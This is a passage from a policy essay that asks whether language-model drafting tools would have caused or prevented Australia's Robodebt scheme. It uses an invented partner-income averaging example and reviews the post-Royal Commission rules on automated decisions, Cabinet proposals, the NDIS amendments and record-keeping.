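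The same tools could help a reviewer. DSS could have asked a model to compare the DHS brief of January 2015 with the proposal of March. The comparison might have shown that the proposal no longer explained averaging, while the expected savings were still about A$1.2 billion.

DHS's compliance staff asked their lawyers about online responses but not about income averaging. An official who already has a model's confidently worded explanation of the Act may see even less reason to consult a lawyer. A model could also help by drafting the right question, such as whether a yearly total can prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, but only if officials want the answer.

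A costing drafted by a model would still need to be tested against real cases. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch, had reservations about putting the Robodebt proposal forward without testing, according to The Mandarin. A model can produce a savings estimate in seconds, but nobody can tell how many of the debts will be genuine without checking a sample.

A Tasmanian case shows how officials might use a model in place of such a check. The state's Treasury questioned a company's claims about the jobs its proposed luxury hotel would create. Other officials said they had deemed the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, describes the case in *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (The Point, November 2026). He doubts that Copilot was equipped to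 assess the numbers, but does not show that they were wrong.

### Effects on recipients

A draft does not by itself place a burden of proof on anyone. Making recipients disprove their debts was a policy choice, and DHS could have used yearly data without it. Carney contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare program in which case officers explained differences in yearly income and gave people an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

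An official who asks a model for the cheapest way to resolve 100,000 discrepancies may well get a process that treats silence as agreement, because that process needs few staff. Asking for the most accurate way could produce a very different proposal. Which of these the official asks for may matter more than which model they use.

A department can withdraw a bad draft before people act on it, without having taken anyone's money. This differs greatly from Robodebt's debt notices, but it does not guarantee safety, because Robodebt's proposal went through the Department of Finance, two other departments and a Cabinet committee before it affected anyone.

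### Warnings and responsibility

Moynihan recounts that DHS compliance officers raised problems with the scheme in early 2016. That December, Australia's main welfare advocacy body asked the government to suspend it. Mulgan found that ministers and senior officials were not interested in learning from such groups. A warning from a model would have made little difference, because ministers and officials were already ignoring the warnings they had.

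Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests another reason known flaws went unchallenged. People dislike uncertainty, and an automated result can look more certain than it is. A well-written draft could have the same effect on a minister's office short of time.

A model's warning is also easier to discard than a colleague's. The DSS adviser who objected to averaging in November 2014 did so in writing, and investigators could still read the objection a decade later. An official who dislikes a model's answer can ask again and save only the new answer.

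This makes it harder to establish who was responsible. Withnell's lawyers argued that he had acted on Golightly's instructions, but the NACC replied that a superior's orders would not excuse deceit. An official who knowingly puts a false statement in a brief would have no better excuse if a model had written it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the official did not know the statement was false, and the official's manager, lawyer and minister all assumed that someone else had checked it.

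The NACC could question Withnell and compare his different accounts of events, but an investigator cannot rely on a model to explain why it wrote a particular sentence months earlier. Saved prompts and drafts would partly make up for this. Mulgan says many key Robodebt meetings and decisions went unrecorded, so a department that kept full logs could leave investigators with better evidence than they had then.

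### Where the comparison is weakest

Robodebt's software applied the same rule until someone changed it, so one legal argument could show that every debt based only on averaging was invalid. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023), Murray, Cheong and Paterson contrast this simple algorithm, whose harms were predictable, with less predictable systems such as ChatGPT. A language model may make different mistakes in two briefs on the same subject, so a reviewer who has approved one still has to check the other.

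People can check what a model wrote without understanding how the model works. A lawyer, for example, can compare a sentence in a brief with the Act. People who received Robodebt letters could not check its rule this way, because DHS did not explain in the letters how it had calculated the debt. Once programmers turn a model's draft into code, the rule becomes as fixed as Robodebt's income averaging was, and auditors can test it.

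Of Robodebt's failures, the deception had the least to do with drafting tools. A better tool would not have made Withnell honest, and it might have helped him write a more convincing assurance. His conduct is therefore poor evidence that models are dangerous, but it gives us reason to doubt that they would prevent another Robodebt.

### Would a model have stopped Robodebt?

Van den Hengel told Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, "If AI had been involved we'd never have had Robodebt," reasoning that the scheme was ideological and AI has no ideology. Browne, who is much more critical of AI in government, wrote that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot Robodebt's flaw.

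Browne describes no test, and ChatGPT could have learned the answer from years of public criticism of income averaging. A fairer comparison would assume that DHS in 2014 had a model that could read the Social Security Act but whose training data included nothing about Robodebt.

The model would have been most likely to correct DHS in June 2014, when Ryman misread the Act as allowing averaging. If he had given it the sections on employment income and asked whether averaging complied, a good model might have pointed out the fortnightly rule, since it had no career to protect or reason to fear Golightly.

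It might also have given tired staff more time to think. Withnell told the NACC that his division's previous 11 or 12 budget measures combined were nowhere near as complex as this one. He said he was exhausted by the start of 2015.

But by late January 2015 DSS had told DHS about the legal problem in writing, and DHS responded by changing the wording. Withnell could have asked a model for a sentence assuring DSS that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. If the model hadn't seen the costing or the earlier drafts, it would have had little reason to suspect that the assurance was false.

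Van den Hengel also described AI as "a set of computer programs that do what people ask them to". A model's output sometimes includes objections to a request, but the description is broadly right for routine drafting. That weakens the claim that AI would have prevented the scheme. A model's lack of fear would also have helped little if the official who had to forward its warning was afraid.

A model would probably have improved the chances of stopping Robodebt if it had been used by DSS or the Department of Finance, which had reasons to question DHS's claims. Their staff could have asked it how DHS would manage so many more reviews without changing its method. The obvious answer was automatic averaging, and finding it might have led someone to seek independent legal advice. A model would probably have changed little if only the compliance branch had used it.

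### An invented case: testing a partner's income

The department, law and figures in this example are invented. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient's partner earns above A$1,000 in that fortnight. The department needs savings for the budget, and an official asks a model for "five ways to reduce overpayments using data we already hold".

One of the five options uses the partner's yearly income from the tax office. The department would divide it by 26 to get a fortnightly average and compare that with the income the recipient reported for the partner. If the average was higher, the department would raise a debt unless the recipient could prove the real figures. The model's output includes a note that the department should confirm this is consistent with the legislation.

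Consider a partner who does seasonal work, earning $3,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and nothing after that. The couple move in together when the season ends. The recipient claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that the partner has no income. The proposed rule would calculate:

average income = 39,000 ÷ 26 = $1,500 a fortnight

overpayment = 0.5 × (1,500 − 1,000) = $250 a fortnight

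debt = 13 × 250 = $3,250

The recipient owes nothing, because the rule has counted wages that the partner earned before the two were a couple. Disproving the debt could be even harder than under Robodebt, because the recipient would need the partner's payslips. If the couple have since separated, the former partner may refuse to provide the payslips or may be dangerous to contact.

The official could stop the proposal at the first step by instead asking, for example, what the department must prove before it can reduce a payment because of a partner's income. The department would have to prove the partner's income in each fortnight, and it does not hold that information.

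Instead, the official puts the option into a brief and asks the model to shorten it to one page. The model drops the note about legislation and shortens the option to "use existing tax data to verify partner income". A busy manager could take this to mean that staff will investigate each mismatch. A lawyer who saw the full rule could stop it by asking how a yearly total shows what someone earned in a fortnight. So could frontline staff or welfare advocates, who would know about seasonal work and separated couples. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended consulting both groups on such changes.

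The Cabinet proposal assumes 100,000 debts averaging $2,000, or $200 million in total. Running the system would cost $20 million, so the net saving would be $180 million. Finance could ask how many of those debts staff would check.

Suppose the department then investigates a sample and finds that only three in ten mismatches involve a real overpayment, averaging $1,000. Investigating all 100,000 cases properly, at four hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $40 million. The promised saving depended entirely on skipping that work, because the investigations would find only 30,000 real debts worth $30 million, and the department would lose $10 million even if it recovered every dollar.

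The Royal Commission recommended that departments give Finance the basis for assumptions like these. It also wanted each New Policy Proposal to state whether the measure needed a change in the law and to include any legal advice on this. Honest answers could stop the proposal before Cabinet approved it. Ministers might respond by asking Parliament to authorise the method. That could make the debts lawful, but the averages would be no more accurate.

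If Cabinet approves the measure unchanged, programmers receive an instruction to divide the partner's yearly income by 26. Their code does this correctly, so it passes any test that only checks it against the instruction. Testers could still find the problem by running the code on couples whose payslips they had. The couple in this example would show a debt of $3,250 instead of zero. Publishing the rule, as the Royal Commission recommended for automated decisions, would give outside experts a chance to find it too.

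Once the letters go out, recipients have to find the error themselves. According to Carney, external tribunal review corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts.

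## Would the rules made since Robodebt catch a bad model-drafted policy?

The rules for Cabinet proposals could catch a bad model-drafted policy, because they apply no matter who or what wrote the draft. But they depend on the department giving correct answers about the law and the savings, and a model may have written those answers too. The rules on automated decisions mostly apply later, when a computer is about to act on people's cases.

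Many of these rules began as Royal Commission recommendations. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the 57, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). It rejected the other, which concerned the secrecy of Cabinet documents. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* lists new funding for this work of A$22.1 million over four years, plus A$4.8 million a year ongoing.

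### Rules on automated decisions

In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Agencies that automated decisions would explain the process in plain language on their websites and give people a clear way to seek review. Independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

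The government accepted both, which committed it only to considering them. By 2024 Parliament had already passed 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions under particular Acts, often with no safeguards. That count comes from *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), researchers at the University of Technology Sydney. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a common framework in late 2024, and the researchers' institute submitted its proposals in January 2025. By May 2026 the department had published no report or recommendations.

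Drafting guidance has filled part of the gap. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), new provisions should include transparency measures and safeguards. These provisions typically also treat a senior person, such as the minister or department head, as having made the automated decision. The guidance is for officials preparing new laws, so it leaves existing laws unchanged.

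In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The announcement placed no new duties on agencies, and many were disclosing little under the existing ones. In January the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner had checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

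Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go further. It would make agencies disclose where they use automated decisions, require human oversight of high-risk ones and give people a right to fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the bill was meant to implement both recommendations. Private members' bills like this one rarely pass without government support.

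Chaney's main example was a tool that decides how much aged-care funding older people receive. Assessors could not override its results, even when they thought the results were wrong. A rule requiring that humans be able to override such tools would address that problem, but it would do nothing about a false statement in a Cabinet proposal.

Chaney's bill and the Attorney-General's framework almost certainly would not cover a language model that drafts a New Policy Proposal, though one or both might cover a model that recommends what to do about one person's payment, depending on how they define automated decision-making.

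The same is true of a new privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information those programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, explains that the duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision. This could cover a model that summarises a claimant's file, but it would not cover one that suggests five ways to reduce overpayments without using anyone's personal information.

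These rules could still expose a bad policy before or soon after it starts. If DHS had published its business rules in 2016, a welfare lawyer could have seen that the system divided yearly income by the number of fortnights. But by then, Cabinet had approved the measure and the government was counting on the savings.

### Automating judgement in the disability scheme

The most ambitious new law on automation concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 774,000 people. The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has since announced in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* that the bill passed.

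The law lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs for "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making a judgement or being satisfied of something. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency head must first issue a written procedure listing circumstances that always lead to a particular result. For example, the answer is always yes if circumstance A is present and always no if circumstance E is present. Any case that fits none of the listed circumstances goes to a person.

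Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect. The agency head must be satisfied that the procedure is consistent with how a person could make the decision, and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer's actions are lawful. After criticism during a Senate inquiry, the government added a requirement to publish each procedure at least seven days before making it.

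A language model could draft such a procedure, and the law as the memorandum describes it would not require anyone to disclose this. The test of objectivity would not catch a rule like Robodebt's either, because a computer can easily establish that a person's yearly income divided by 26 exceeds a limit. The rule would fail only if someone asked whether an official could lawfully reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The law requires the agency head to consider that question, and the memorandum suggests getting legal advice on the business rules.

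The agency head's failure to take reasonable steps does not by itself make the computer's decisions invalid. The government's reason is that the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and doubt about their validity could disrupt people's support. Courts can still overturn a decision that is unlawful for another reason, as an averaged debt would be.

Brennan and colleagues objected that only the agency head could replace a computer's wrong decision outside the normal review process. They expected a backlog and pointed out that nobody could compel the agency head to consider a request. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions, and they wanted Parliament to forbid this unless it clearly benefited the person affected.

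The law does not cover most uses of a model to advise a decision-maker. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an agency generally needs no special legal authority to use a program that only helps a person decide, such as by doing calculations or recommending an outcome. The person who receives the recommendation is then responsible for catching mistakes, but people often fail to notice when a model is wrong.

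Late amendments added a safeguard that would have helped with Robodebt. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must now tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money. An honest explanation of an averaged debt would have shown people what to challenge, but they would still have had to find their old payslips.

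### Rules on Cabinet proposals

Recommendations 15.1 to 15.6 deal with the documents that misled Cabinet in 2015:

- 15.1: Every New Policy Proposal should state whether the measure needs a change in the law to operate lawfully. This is separate from whether the government needs a law to authorise the spending.
- 15.2: Departments should attach any legal advice on that question.
- 15.3: The proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.
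- 15.4: The checklist should make clear what advice the department received, about which risks and from whom.
- 15.5 and 15.6: For measures that enforce welfare rules, Services Australia and DSS should record the basis for their savings assumptions and give it to the Department of Finance to test.

None of these depends on how the department produced the draft. If a model wrote that a proposal "needs no legislative amendment", the department would have to support that statement as if an official had written it. The separate question about spending also addresses a confusion from March 2015, when advice that the government could pay for Robodebt may have reassured officials about the debts.

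The government weakened recommendation 15.2 by accepting it only in principle. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government thought "clear, concise and succinct summaries" would help ministers more than full legal advices. Ministers with dozens of proposals to read probably would prefer a summary. But a summary can leave out an objection made in the full advice, and writing summaries is an obvious task to give a language model.

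A department can comply with Recommendation 15.3 by stating that the Australian Government Solicitor did not carry out a review, because the recommendation does not require one. That statement is useful only if it leads a minister or another department to ask for a review.

A proposal's sponsor may also lack the relevant legal advice. DSS never passed its December 2014 advice to DHS, so DHS could not have attached it. The Robodebt Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agreement between the two agencies require them to disclose legal advice to each other when their work overlaps.

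The rules on savings also have a gap. They name only Services Australia and DSS, although other departments make policies that can cut people's payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for example, is responsible for the jobseeker penalties that Deloitte reviewed.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission thought these changes should be enough to prevent the same type of corrupt conduct, and it made no new recommendations. This is weak evidence that the rules would catch an honest mistake, because the finding concerns officials who deceive each other, and an official who believes a model's wrong answer isn't deceiving anyone.

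### When a model also writes the supporting documents

Suppose an official uses a model to draft a proposal, then asks the model whether the measure needs legislation and pastes the answer into the summary of legal issues. The form would be complete even though nobody had checked the law. The new checklist offers some protection because the official has to state who gave the advice. An official who answered honestly would have to say that no lawyer did, and a careful reader would notice.

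That protection disappears if a busy lawyer approves the model's text without doing the analysis, even though the checklist would still correctly name a lawyer. A second opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor would help only if its lawyers started from the Act and a full description of the scheme rather than the first summary.

Under government guidance issued since Robodebt, officials also cannot disregard legal advice on the ground that it is still a draft. At Services Australia, lawyers must record why they left an advice unfinished. These rules concern advice from lawyers. If a model's output includes a warning that a proposal may be unlawful, an official can probably delete it without breaking the rules.

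A model can produce an equally tidy explanation of a savings estimate. In the earlier invented example, the department might cite tax records as the source for its 100,000 income mismatches. The records would support that number but not the assumption that every mismatch was a debt.

### The AI policy and the record of what officials asked

Australia also has a policy on responsible AI use in government, which the Digital Transformation Agency administers. It requires agencies to name officials responsible for AI and publish statements such as the one from DSS. The current version, which took effect in December 2025, adds impact assessments for uses that meet certain risk criteria, such as materially influencing administrative decisions or exposing the public to AI output that no person has reviewed.

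An assistant that helps staff write briefs could fall outside those criteria, because an official reads its text and the assistant doesn't decide anyone's case. Even if an agency did assess the assistant, it would assess the tool in general. The assessment might cover privacy, security and training, but it would not reveal that a particular proposal got the income test wrong.

Records matter more for finding out afterwards what went wrong. Commonwealth officials may not freely destroy government records, but they can throw away minor working material. An official who asked a model the same question six times could easily regard the five unused answers as rough notes, even if one contained the only warning. The Royal Commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, but these would preserve that warning only if they covered rejected answers.

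Freedom of information law lets anyone request documents that a department holds, including electronic ones. People can therefore request a saved prompt, as they can an email, but they usually cannot obtain a deleted one. Departments can refuse to release legal advice, Cabinet documents and some records of internal deliberation. A prompt used to prepare a New Policy Proposal could fall under any of these exemptions.

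The Royal Commission wanted the section of the Act that exempts Cabinet documents from disclosure repealed. Departments would then have needed a public interest reason to keep each one confidential. The government refused, arguing that ministers and senior officials must be able to give Cabinet frank advice. The exemption therefore still keeps Cabinet proposals from outside specialists like the academic who exposed Deloitte's invented sources.

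### Why courts rarely examine advice

Courts review how officials use legal power. Officials use such power when they send a debt notice, because it demands money from a particular person, who can ask a judge whether the law allowed it. A brief to a minister changes nobody's rights, so if the minister ignores it, a court has nothing to set aside.

Cabinet's approval of a budget measure is usually no easier to challenge. Courts generally leave such choices to ministers and Parliament, and the approval does not itself create a debt. No recipient could have challenged the Robodebt New Policy Proposal in court in 2015, even if someone had leaked it. Deanna Amato could sue only after Centrelink had raised a debt against her.

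One exception is *Ainsworth v Criminal Justice Commission* (1992), in which the High Court declared that the commission had treated the gaming machine maker Leonard Ainsworth and his company unfairly by criticising them in a report without hearing from them first. The court could not quash the report, which had no legal effect. A policy brief rarely names the people it will harm, so this exception would seldom help them.

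Advice can still matter as evidence. The two class members who sought to reopen the Robodebt settlement relied on documents about what officials had known. A department that keeps its prompts might have to show a court that a model warned it about a scheme. This would help the people harmed, but it also gives officials a reason not to want the prompts kept.

### What more rules would add

Existing duties of honesty and care may not be enough to catch a bad model-drafted policy, because similar duties existed in 2015 and did not prevent Robodebt. The government has also conceded that the Royal Commission's recommendations were not enough on their own to prevent another Robodebt. The argument against special rules for model-drafted policy is that public servants already have these duties, ministers answer for what they take to Cabinet, and a false statement is equally false whoever drafted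 it. AI-specific forms could also distract officials from checking the law. These are good reasons to avoid rules that only add paperwork.

The easiest proposal to implement is to make officials disclose when a model has written or substantially revised a document, which would add about a sentence to each one. Reviewers would then know to look for invented sources, and such a disclosure might have led DEWR to check Deloitte's references sooner. But if nearly every brief includes the same sentence, readers will stop noticing it. A more useful disclosure would identify which parts the model wrote and who checked them against the original sources.

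Keeping prompts, outputs and source documents would make it harder to discard an unwelcome warning without anyone noticing. Storage is cheap, and GovAI Chat already keeps logs. The bigger problem is that officials might avoid asking awkward questions, or ask them on personal accounts. Departments could reduce this risk by keeping full records only for work that leads to a Cabinet proposal, although it is often hard to know at the start which work will.

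An independent legal opinion would address Robodebt's central flaw more directly. But DSS's own staff identified the flaw in 2014, and their advice did not reach Cabinet. An outside opinion would therefore need to go straight to Finance and the Cabinet committee, and answer a precise question such as "Can this evidence prove a debt under the Act?" Lawyers could not do this well for all 51 proposals from one portfolio in a few weeks, so the government could limit the requirement to measures that cut payments, raise debts or change how officials assess income.

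Departments could also test a scheme on real, anonymised records before launch. For a debt scheme, staff would compare the debts it calculated with the correct amounts from payslips. The sample need not be large to reveal a common error. If one debt in ten were false, the chance that a random sample of 30 debts would contain no false ones is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

If only one in 100 were false, the department would need to check about 300 cases for similar confidence. At the rates in the earlier invented example, four hours a case and $100 an hour, that would cost $120,000. Obtaining the payslips would add to this, but the cost would still be tiny beside the roughly $565 million the scheme lost. The department would also need to handle the records carefully, because people can sometimes be recognised in the data even after their names are removed.

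A trial helps only if someone acts on the results. DHS went ahead with Robodebt despite warning signs in its 2014 test on past records and its 2015 pilot. Departments should therefore decide before a trial what error rate would stop the scheme, and send the results to Finance whether good or bad.

Consultation can uncover problems that neither lawyers nor a sample would reveal, such as a recipient being unable to safely ask a former partner for payslips. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended consulting frontline staff while designing new programs, and the main advocacy bodies before putting changes to social security into practice. The government accepted both recommendations. However, consultation before a change takes effect can still come after Cabinet has approved the measure and the government has included its savings in the budget.

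Earlier consultation takes time, and details of a budget measure could leak. A department can avoid some of the delay and risk by asking only about the method. Before Robodebt, DHS could have asked Centrelink staff and welfare advocates how many casual workers earn the same amount every fortnight, and how many keep payslips for five years, without mentioning a new debt scheme.
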